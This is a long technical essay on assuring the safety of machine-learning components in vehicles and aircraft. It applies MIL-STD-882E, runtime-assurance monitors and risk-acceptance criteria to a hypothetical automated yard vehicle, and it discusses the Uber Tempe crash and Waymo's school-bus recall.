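| Detector setting | Catastrophic mishaps per life | Lost-time injuries per life |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.0004 (1D, Serious) | 1 (3A, Serious) |
| More sensitive: half the misses, twice the needless stops | 0.0002 (1D, Serious) | 2 (3A, Serious) |
| Less sensitive: three times the misses, a fifth of the needless stops | 0.0012 (1C, High) | 0.2 (3A, Serious) |

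No setting in the table improves either label. The more sensitive setting prevents 0.0002 catastrophic mishaps per vehicle but adds one lost-time injury, or 5,000 injuries for each death or total disability prevented. A yard might reasonably reject that trade-off. Keeping lorries further behind the vehicle would reduce injuries from needless stops without making the detector miss more people.

The scanner also has false alarms. If it stops the vehicle for no reason once every 100 hours, that adds 200 hard stops and about 0.2 injuries over the vehicle's life. This harm is small compared with the benefit of removing 99% of the collisions, but the assessment should include it.

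### A monitor that can overrule the detector

A scanner that can cut the drive is a simple form of *runtime assurance*, in which a well-understood monitor watches an untrusted component during use and takes control away from it when necessary. The main aviation standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21. Its authors had uncrewed aircraft in mind but allow for its use on crewed aircraft and ground systems. The untrusted part, which may include machine learning, is called the complex function. Four trusted parts surround it:

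- An input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting impossible values or comparing independent sensors.
- A safety monitor judges whether the system is about to leave a safe state.
- A recovery function provides a safe alternative command.
- A switch passes on either the complex function's command or the recovery command, as the monitor directs.

For the yard vehicle, the complex function would be the detector and the driving program that uses it. The monitor would compare the scanner's distance readings with the vehicle's speed, and the recovery function would apply the brakes.

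ASTM separates the limit the system must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them has to allow for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. At 30 km/h, the yard vehicle needs about 6 metres to stop once it starts braking. If the scanner, monitor and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels 2.5 metres before it begins to slow. The monitor therefore has to act when an object is still at least 8.5 metres away, plus a margin for error.

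This calculation also shows when the monitor can't help. ASTM defines the system's *coverage* as the situations in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. A worker who steps out 5 metres ahead of the vehicle is outside the coverage, however quickly the scanner detects them. A worker 10 metres ahead on ice is also outside it if the brakes can't stop the vehicle in time. The designer must ensure that the system is used only within its coverage. Halving the speed to 15 km/h would reduce the distance needed to stop to less than 3 metres and bring many close encounters within the coverage. The figure of one scanner failure in 100 misses is fair only if it includes workers who step out too close for the vehicle to stop.

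ASTM's standard requires the developer to build the trusted parts to the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires. In return, the developer may use a complex function that has never been through the usual aviation process, and can update it later with fewer changes to the approval. This suits a detector that the developer expects to retrain often. But ASTM also advises against using a monitor to compensate for a badly designed complex function, and asks designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate.

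False alarms are the main obstacle to keeping the monitor simple. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour conventional "guards" because they think near-complete understanding of a learned component is infeasible. They acknowledge that guards often have to perceive their surroundings, such as other vehicles on a road, which is difficult without machine learning. They propose putting simpler guards around any that use machine learning, ending with guards that engineers can assure conventionally.

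A simple guard is enough for the yard because its vehicle can stop for anything nearby, whether a person or a crate, without much disruption. If the scanner stopped the vehicle for every trailer parked beside the lane, the yard would soon need a monitor that could recognise people. That monitor would probably need machine learning too, and if the developer trained it on similar pictures, it might miss the same man in the dark raincoat.

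### How much time a person has

ASTM also lets a person act as the recovery function. Its most detailed example, a system already in use on US Air Force F-16s, instead treats the pilot as the untrusted function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Pilots are occasionally disoriented or unconscious, and there may be no time to check.

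Time also limits what the yard's supervisor can do. If a worker is in full view 40 metres ahead and the detector misses them, the supervisor has about 4 seconds to notice, decide and press the stop button before the vehicle gets too close to stop in time. If the worker steps out 12 metres ahead, the supervisor has about 0.7 seconds, minus any delay in the video and radio links.

Suppose the supervisor watches five vehicles, giving each a fifth of their attention, and half of the detector's misses leave enough time to react. The supervisor then prevents at most one collision in ten. Without a scanner, catastrophic mishaps would fall only from 0.04 to 0.036 per vehicle life, which is still 1B and High. Even a supervisor who prevented nine in ten would only reduce the figure to 0.004, which is 1C and still High. If the supervisor and the detector rely on the same camera, heavy rain may cause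 both to fail.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how several barriers can fail together. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and video.

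| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
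| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel. The software had detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who did.

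Uber added the one-second delay, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the software didn't warn the operator when the delay began. If a crash was still avoidable after one second, the car would brake as hard as its limit of 7 metres per second squared allowed. If a crash was unavoidable within that limit, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

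If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit the woman at about 18 mph. That would have lowered her risk of death from about 22% to about 1%, according to the injury curve that Rosén and Sander fitted to German collisions. The real benefit would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force and the software limited how fast they could do so. Still, the delay used up most of the time in which braking could have helped.

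Uber's worry about needless braking was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of those cars had braked without cause. Uber's mistake was to reduce false alarms by relying on a person whose attention it did little to check.

Uber had also switched off another backup, the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, whenever its software was driving. It did so because its radar and the Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But in a British research centre's track tests, it also avoided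 a dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

The operator had streamed a television programme throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would probably have avoided the woman or hit her less hard. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention among the contributing factors. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras facing the operator.

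Multiplying a software failure rate by an operator failure rate would have treated the two as independent, when they were closely linked. The software held back braking in the most urgent emergencies, which left the operator the least time, because Uber expected the operator to act. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, phased out the braking delay and let its software brake hard even when it could only soften an impact.

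### Attention and handover

The operator's behaviour was extreme, but the NTSB found that the underlying problem, *automation complacency*, is common: people monitor a system less well when it usually works. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are more likely to overlook a failure when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its human backup less reliable. The NTSB's summary is that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring. This evidence shows the direction of the effect but doesn't provide a failure rate that an engineer could enter in a fault tree.

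The yard vehicle would be hard to monitor. At 0.4 misses per 20,000 hours, a supervisor watching five vehicles would see one miss a worker about once every 10,000 hours on duty, or once in five years of full-time work. Over the same period, they would see about 2,500 needless stops, so nearly everything they noticed would make the vehicles seem too cautious.

Taking control can also create a hazard, even if the person is paying attention. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to list ways a transfer of control between a person and an AI system can go wrong. The system may signal for help too late or stop checking itself before the person has taken over. The person may take over without understanding what is happening, or fail to complete the transfer. At the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, an incomplete change from automatic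 to manual control of the control rods let reactor power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds.

The analysis includes no estimate of how often such errors happen, but its list of them is useful for the yard to test against. For example, if the supervisor starts to steer a vehicle remotely, the driving program might stop braking for people while the supervisor assumes it still does. A stop button is safer than remote steering because the supervisor takes over fewer tasks, though somebody still has to check the lane before restarting the vehicle.

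The engineer should measure how the supervisor performs before counting them as a barrier. The yard could put a dummy in a vehicle's path without warning, with the detector's braking command switched off and the scanner still active at short range. By the earlier formula for a test with no failures, 29 successful stops in a row would show with 95% confidence that the supervisor fails less than one time in ten under those conditions. The tests would have to include night shifts, the ends of long shifts, and dummies that appear close to the vehicle. Frequent tests would keep the supervisor more alert than real misses five years apart would, so the yard could rely on the result only if it kept running the tests.

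## When may a hazard be closed, and what reopens it?

After the yard has tested its detector, scanner and supervisor, someone has to decide whether the vehicle may run among people. Under MIL-STD-882E, the grounds for that decision are recorded in a *hazard tracking system*, a database that the contractor and the government share. For each hazard, the Department of Defense requires the system to record at least the possible mishaps, the risk assessments, the measures the programme considered and chose, proof that they reduce the risk, the hazard's status, and every decision to accept the risk.

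### The hazard record

*Initial risk* is the first assessment of a hazard, and it stays in the record as a fixed baseline. *Target risk* is the level the program manager plans to reach with the chosen measures. *Event risk* applies to one hardware and software configuration during one event, such as a test or the start of operational use, so a system may need several event assessments during its life.

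With the whole-life numbers used for the busier yard, a half-finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Vehicle drives towards a person whom the detector has missed |
| Mishap | Collision that kills a worker or disables them permanently and totally |
| Initial risk | 0.04 per vehicle life with no scanner (1B, High) |
| Measures considered | Footbridge and fence, scanner, lower speed, supervisor with a stop button |
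| Measure chosen | Scanner |
| Target risk | 0.0004 per vehicle life (1D, Serious) |
| Event risk | Trials with dummies, staff behind a wall (1E, Medium) |
| Verification | Scanner fitted to all vehicles; tests in rain still to come |
| Acceptance | For the trials only |

The programme must check both that each measure is in place and that it works. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that every vehicle has a scanner, but it takes much longer to find out whether the scanner stops the vehicle for people the detector misses.

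Suppose the rain tests reveal the common cause described earlier, and the scanner fails in one in ten misses. The estimate rises to 0.004 per vehicle life, which is 1C and High, so the hazard must stay open. If the yard keeps its vehicles parked during heavy rain, half of the misses disappear. The target is then met if the scanner fails in no more than one in 50 of the remaining misses. The team must also record and test this new measure. A rain sensor that cuts the drive would be better than an instruction to the supervisor, since the Department of Defense ranks procedures among the weakest measures.

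### Eliminated, verified or accepted

The standard's mandatory definitions don't include one for a closed hazard, and people use the word in different senses.

- *The hazard no longer exists.* If a fence and footbridge make it impossible for anyone to enter the lane, the probability level is F and there is no risk left to accept. A fence with a gate wouldn't qualify.
- *The measures work.* Tests may show that the scanner performs as planned, but some risk remains and nobody may have agreed to it.
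- *An official has accepted the risk.* This can happen with hardly any test results, for example when an official accepts a High risk for a short trial.

*Hazard closure* is best reserved for a recorded decision that the measures work and that someone with the authority to accept the residual risk has done so. If the status field contains only "closed", the next engineer can't tell why the hazard was closed.

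### Who may accept the risk

MIL-STD-882E defines *acceptable risk* without a number, as whatever risk the appropriate authority will accept without further mitigation. A great deal therefore depends on who that authority is. The 2012 text refers readers to a general acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02, but the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), or DoDI 5000.88, has since replaced that instruction's section on systems engineering. The established division of authority is:

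| Risk level | Who may accept it | User representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency | Must concur |
| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Must concur |
| Medium or Low | Program manager | Takes part, but formal concurrence isn't required |

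For a test, the user representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. The representative must be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, so a junior officer can't concur with a High risk on behalf of the people exposed.

The discovery about rain would move the decision up one office. The boundary between Remote and Improbable matters even more, because a Catastrophic hazard rated Improbable doesn't need approval from outside the programme. The programme manager is responsible for the assessment and would also accept the lower figure, so an estimate just below that boundary deserves an independent check.

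The titles of the officials who accept risk may soon change. The Department of War's (formerly Defense) *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, part of a reform begun in November 2025, gives new portfolio acquisition executives the authority to direct programme outcomes. GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*, an analysis for government contractors, describes plans to update the 5000-series instructions and delegate more decisions. A programme should check which instruction is in force on the day a risk is accepted.

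### Unfinished software tasks

A programme that hasn't specified or completed the tasks required by the software criticality index must still record the software's contribution to risk, as High for an index of 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that the proper authority can accept the risk, and must document the choice.

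For conventional software, this gives managers a good reason to finish the work. But the yard vehicle's detector has an index of 1, and Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that a programme probably couldn't complete the required tasks for a learned function. The detector's contribution would then be High however much the programme spent, even though the calculated collision risk is 1D (Serious).

The programme could take the High rating to the component acquisition executive and explain which required tasks it couldn't finish. Or it could give the detector less authority, as Nagy and Sivapragasam advise, and move it to control category 3. Any required task left unfinished would then be rated Serious.

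It could also propose substitute tasks, such as an analysis of the training data and a test for each type of situation. The Department of Defense allows tailored tables with formal approval, but advises that they meet or exceed the original tasks. Whether an analysis of pictures meets or exceeds an analysis of code is a matter of judgement. Analysing only the short program that runs the network and calling the code analysis complete would be a mistaken way to settle that question.

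### Known defects

Once testers know of a particular defect, the example criteria in the standard's optional appendix rate it by the independent safeguards that remain. It isn't obvious that one missed picture is a defect, but a repeated failure to detect crouching workers is close enough that a cautious engineer would rate it as one. The rating then depends on where the worker is:

| Where the detector misses the worker | Safeguards that can still act | Rating |
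|---|---|---|
| 40 metres ahead, dry weather | Scanner and supervisor | Medium |
| 10 metres ahead, dry weather | Scanner | Serious |
| 5 metres ahead, any weather | None in time | High |
| Any distance, heavy rain | None that the engineer can rely on | High |

Only functioning safeguards count under the criteria, so a scanner that can't stop the vehicle in time doesn't count. The programme should either keep the vehicle out of the situations in the bottom two rows or accept a High risk for them. A false alarm that directly causes a spilt load is also Serious, because a spilt load is a Marginal mishap.

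The rules for unfinished tasks are mandatory when a contract invokes the standard, while the criteria for defects are only guidance. A good defect rating can't cancel the High rating for missing analysis, because counting two safeguards doesn't show what else an analysis would have found.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Outside defence, engineers have developed several tests for deciding whether a residual risk is low enough.

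In Britain, employers have a legal duty to reduce risks to a level *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Under a 1949 court ruling, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, treats a worker's yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 as intolerable in nearly all circumstances, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

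French railways use a comparison called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The new system can be worse for one hazard if it makes up for this elsewhere.

A *positive risk balance* test compares the harm expected from an automated system with the harm people cause. The German transport ministry's ethics commission proposed this test for automated driving in 2017, arguing that authorities should license such systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

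These tests can give different results for the same vehicle. Suppose human drivers in the yard would cause 0.002 deaths or total disabilities per vehicle life, while the automated vehicle causes 0.0004. The automated vehicle has a positive risk balance because it is five times as safe. But suppose a second scanner, aimed between the parked trailers, would halve the remaining risk for $500 per vehicle. It would prevent 0.0002 mishaps per vehicle life, worth $2,000 if each mishap counts as a $10 million loss. The vehicle therefore fails the ALARP test until the yard fits the scanner.

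Conversely, the vehicle could pass ALARP but fail the comparison with human drivers if those drivers caused only 0.0003 such mishaps and the cheapest remaining improvement cost $100,000 per vehicle. A British inspector might argue that keeping the drivers is itself a reasonably practicable measure, in which case the vehicle would fail both tests.

The same issue arose in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's claim that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, while an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's estimate is right, the car hit her at less than half the speed a human driver would have. The National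 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including their speed. This matters under ALARP even if the car braked well, because a car that had approached more slowly might not have hit the child at all.

### Criteria and targets under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a fault, leaves the developer to choose and justify an *acceptance criterion*, which states what level of risk is reasonable. The criterion can be based on ALARP, GAMAB or a positive risk balance. The developer then sets a *validation target*, such as a number of hours without a certain event, to show that the vehicle meets the criterion.

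For the yard vehicle, the criterion might be 0.0004 catastrophic mishaps in 20,000 hours, or 2 in 100 million per hour. Testing this directly would take about 150 million hours without a mishap, at 95% confidence. The developer can instead work backwards to the hazardous action. The scanner fails in one of 100 misses and one collision in ten is catastrophic, so:

Acceptable rate of missed workers = 0.00000002 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.00002 per hour

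For a rate of one miss in 50,000 hours, the validation target becomes 150,000 hours without a miss. Fifty vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would need nine months to reach it.

The test is 1,000 times shorter because the calculation treats the scanner's performance and the injury risk as known. If the scanner actually fails in one of ten misses, the target should be 1.5 million hours. Testers must also notice every miss, including those in which the scanner stopped the vehicle and nothing else happened.

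### What a closure statement should contain

An official who accepts a risk should be able to see exactly what they are accepting. MIL-STD-882E requires much of this information, but it was not written with learned components in mind. The table separates the standard's requirements from additions based on the testing and documentation methods described earlier.

| Item | Possible entry for the yard | Required by MIL-STD-882E | Proposed addition |
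|---|---|---|---|
| Action and mishap | Drives on with a person in the path; death or total disability | Hazard and associated mishap | The action in its situation |
| Operational design domain | Paved yard, up to 30 km/h, day or night, no ice or heavy rain | Analysis of the intended use and environment | An explicit list of limits |
| Rate and confidence | At most one miss in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence | Severity, probability and any numerical definitions | The confidence level and the test behind it |
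| Barriers credited | Scanner stops the vehicle in 99 of 100 misses; supervisor not counted | Chosen measures and their verification | Performance after the detector has already failed |
| Version | Detector 4.2, camera and scanner models, dated training and test sets | System configuration and supporting documents | The exact data and trained weights |
| Acceptance | Name, office, date and any user concurrence | All risk acceptances, with concurrence for High and Serious | A short account of what remains unknown |
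| Conditions that void it | Retraining, a new camera, a new site, or nine misses in a year | Review of changes and new field data | Limits set in advance |

Each number needs its own evidence. It takes 299 consecutive trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the scanner catches at least 99 of every 100 workers the detector misses. Those trials should concentrate on situations where the detector fails, such as poor light and crouching workers.

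The limit of nine misses is based on the detector's claimed miss rate of one in 10,000. Fifty vehicles would meet about 40,000 people a year, so at that rate they would miss about four. If the claimed rate is correct, there is only about a 2% chance of nine or more misses in a year. Setting the limit beforehand stops the people running the programme from explaining away each miss as it happens.

NHTSA's questions after an incident are a useful check on the list, though they aren't a template for closing hazards. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, what its operational design domain was in each area, and which software and hardware version was running in each incident. It also asked for the criteria by which the car or a remote assistant could decide to proceed, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version after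 each design change. A company with a good closure statement would have most of those answers on file.

### What reopens a hazard

The Department of Defense requires the programme office to keep the hazard record current for the life of the system. The office must consider changes to the hardware, software, interfaces, users and missions, as well as mishaps and data on the system's condition. If the evidence shows that a risk is higher or lower than previously thought, the proper authority must accept the revised risk. People who manage risk also need to hear about changes, for example by taking part in configuration control, the process for approving them.

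Retraining is a change to the software, even if nobody edits a line of code. It can alter any of the detector's answers, including those it previously got right. Suppose the developer of the vehicle in the quieter yard, with 200 encounters a year, adds thousands of pictures of crouching workers and retrains the detector:

| Situation | Hazardous actions per year before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walking, daylight | 0.015 | 0.015 |
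| Worker walking, dark or rain | 0.045 | 0.225 |
| Worker crouching in dark clothes | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.26 |

A developer who tested only the crouching workers would report a sevenfold improvement even though the vehicle had become more dangerous, so the whole set of situations needs testing again. MIL-STD-882E doesn't specify how much of the old evidence may carry over to a retrained model, so the programme has to justify any of it that it uses.

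A change of use can reopen the hazard even if the software stays the same. If the yard adds a night shift, the engineer can recalculate the risk from the new mix of encounters, provided the closure covered darkness. If the yard starts hauling trailers on a public road, the closure no longer applies, because its tests never included cyclists or children.

Field data can reopen a hazard quickly. The earlier estimate was 0.004 collisions per vehicle life, which is about 0.04 a year across 50 vehicles. If that estimate is right, the chance of a collision in the first year is only about 4%, so the yard should review its assumptions after one collision rather than wait for a second.

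### Waymo's school-bus recall

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals end. In late 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it too early. Most of the dates here come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account. The investigation's opening date comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

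| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release that introduced the problem, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traced to the problem |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
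| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had not caused the problem before. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car would move on. A team that reviewed only the prediction software might not have thought to reopen the hazard of passing a school bus.

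Waymo reported no collisions and said the car's sensors could still detect people while it passed a bus. The argument that this barrier remained may well be sound, but the barrier had little room for error. The Austin school district reported that one car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

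Published counts of the violations differ because they measure different things. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the problem, all from 25 September to 14 November. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) mentions 19 incidents documented by the Austin district alone. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet quotes the district's complaint that five came after a reassuring letter from Waymo on 5 November. Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so those five incidents alone don't show that the fix failed.

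Before choosing a recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company's chief safety officer told KSAT that the fix had made the cars better than human drivers at this. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, when he announced the recall on 5 December, he also cited a much lower rate of pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers have. A positive risk balance doesn't remove the legal duty to stop, and Waymo issued the recall anyway.

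An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how weak a comparison with human drivers can be. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. Four other vehicles went past. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed. Five of the six vehicles that broke the law were ordinary passenger vehicles, so an automated car could outperform these drivers and still be unacceptable to a school.

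The fix had been on the cars for eight weeks by then. It addressed a software error that made the car try to get out of the way, but in this case the car had stopped and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo had removed one of at least two causes of the hazardous action. This is a good reason to write a closure statement about the action, passing a stopped bus, and to list every known cause under it. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, they too would need a different explanation.

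Counting encounters would have given a better test of the fix. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If that means 5,000, the 12 citations over about seven weeks come to one per 3,000 encounters, though police probably didn't cite every violation. Showing with 95% confidence that the new rate was below one in 3,000 would take about 9,000 encounters without a violation, or less than two weeks of driving. The test would have to count every violation in Waymo's own recordings, whatever its cause.

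By late January, the Austin count had reached 23. NHTSA later opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents. The original hazard was therefore open again, and the fix may never have closed it.

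Waymo handled a later problem with construction zones more cautiously. According to its recall report to NHTSA (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The equivalent for school buses would have been the pause that Austin's schools requested, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. That pause would have covered the time when the car passed the bus on 12 January, at about 7:55 a.m.

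## What do certifying bodies now ask of learned components?

The yard's closure statement combined a measured miss rate with evidence about training data, barriers and software versions. A certifier would probably want most of this, but whether the rules require the miss rate depends on the sector. None of the main schemes sets a maximum failure probability for learned components in general. Some set a limit for the whole vehicle, or for failure of the whole system, and the developer must work out what that limit implies for the learned part. Most rules written specifically for machine learning were still drafts or proposals in late 2026.

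### Defence

US programmes still use MIL-STD-882E. In September 2026, the newest version listed in a commercial catalogue of Department of Defense standards was from September 2023, which is revision E with its first changes. In their 2024 briefing for NDIA, a US defence industry association, DeLuca and Vega explained that the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments if it got approval, with revision G as the next increment. Mutuel lists machine learning and harm to civilians among the topics for revision F.

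Until then, a programme needs a probability for each mishap but not for the learned component that contributes to it. The programme instead assigns the component a software criticality index, which may require a code analysis that reveals little about a trained network.

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) helps certify that equipment is safe for soldiers, in its intended use and surroundings, before the Army releases it. In a 2024 briefing, Mutuel, who works there, judged that current safety requirements were probably not suited to AI. The office had begun to update its software safety policy, AMCOM Regulation 385-17. The plan covers how the office assesses defects and works out how much software contributes to a system's risk, as well as the criteria for severity, control authority and level of rigor.

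The briefing lists these criteria without giving new ones. For the yard vehicle, the criteria for control authority and defects would need the most work. Control authority in MIL-STD-882E depends on whether an independent safeguard has time to act, and for the detector that changes with the worker's distance. The standard also has no rule for whether an expected error counts as a defect. If the developer has claimed one miss in 10,000, somebody has to decide whether the first miss is a defect or part of the claimed rate.

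Mutuel also sorts AI systems by the role left to people. At level 1 the system assists a person, and at level 2 it works with one. At level 3A it decides or acts by itself but a person can override it, and at level 3B nobody can override it. The safety office expects requests to release systems up to level 3A.

The supervisor's stop button would put the yard vehicle at level 3A. But when a worker steps out 12 metres ahead, the supervisor has about 0.7 seconds to react, so the vehicle is effectively at level 3B in that encounter. An assessor who classified the vehicle by the button alone would overestimate the protection the button gives.

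The Army office wants evidence about much more than code, including hazards in the data, whether training covers the situations that matter for safety, and whether testing is independent of training. It also wants limits on *pruning*, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. A pruned detector could keep nearly the same average score while missing many more crouching workers. After release, the commands that receive a system would be responsible for monitoring it.

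Mutuel argues that local initiatives like this one are necessary because technology is changing faster than the Army can revise its regulations. But a contractor who sells the same vehicle to two services may have to meet two sets of criteria. The Department of the Air Force (2026), for example, has its own supplement on system and software safety for one engineering and test centre, and the supplement became mandatory there in May.

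### Civil aviation

The aviation industry has gone furthest in drafting a standard for learned components. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft of the standard the two bodies are writing. The standard would cover aircraft and air traffic systems. It would also fill a gap in DO-178C, which calls for developers to trace source code back to requirements, because nobody can trace a neural network's weights this way.

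The draft applies to a *machine learning constituent*, meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. In the yard vehicle, the constituent would include the detector and the code that prepares each picture for it. This boundary is sensible because an error in resizing the pictures could make the detector miss people, just as a flaw in its training could.

The first issue has narrow limits:

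- It covers only *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples marked with the right answer.
- The model must not go on learning after the developer has finished training it.
- An airborne learned item can be at most at software level C, the level for failures whose worst effect is Major.

Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment. If the assessment leads to a level above C, they can't use the standard. A detector whose misses could kill somebody would normally be too critical to qualify. It might qualify if an independent conventional safeguard let the designers assign it a lower level, as aviation rules sometimes allow.

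In their draft, SAE International and EUROCAE judge the safety of a learned component by its performance against thresholds and accepted errors, which implies that developers have to measure how often it is wrong. But once the model is in service, they treat it as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They attribute random failures only to the supporting hardware, such as sensors and processors.

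For the yard vehicle, a developer might set a threshold of one miss in 1,000 encounters. A detector that misses one person in 1,100 and another that misses one in a million would both be correct, but the first would leave far more people for the scanner to detect. If an engineer took "correct" to mean that the detector needed no entry in the fault tree, the calculated chance of a failure to brake would fall from one in 470,000 encounters to about one in seven million, or about a fifteenth of the true risk. The safety calculation should therefore include the measured error rate even when the model has met its threshold.

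The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page lists a target date of 31 December 2026. A second issue would add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, so a developer who followed it would still need other evidence that pilots can notice and correct a model's mistakes.

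The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance on AI in stages. Issue 02 of its concept paper, dated March 2024 (EASA, 2026), covers systems that assist people or work together with them. A proposed Issue 03, published in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a remote person or with nobody present. Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA has also proposed binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each field of aviation. EASA did not include the second proposal in its September 2026 list of recent work, so applicants then had plenty of guidance but no finished set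 of European rules for learned components.

The evidence EASA expects is close to what the yard's safety engineer wanted. The regulator suggests asking applicants:

- what the system is for, and what nobody should use it for;
- how they selected and labelled the data, and whether the data represent real use;
- whether testing covered abnormal and rare conditions as well as normal ones;
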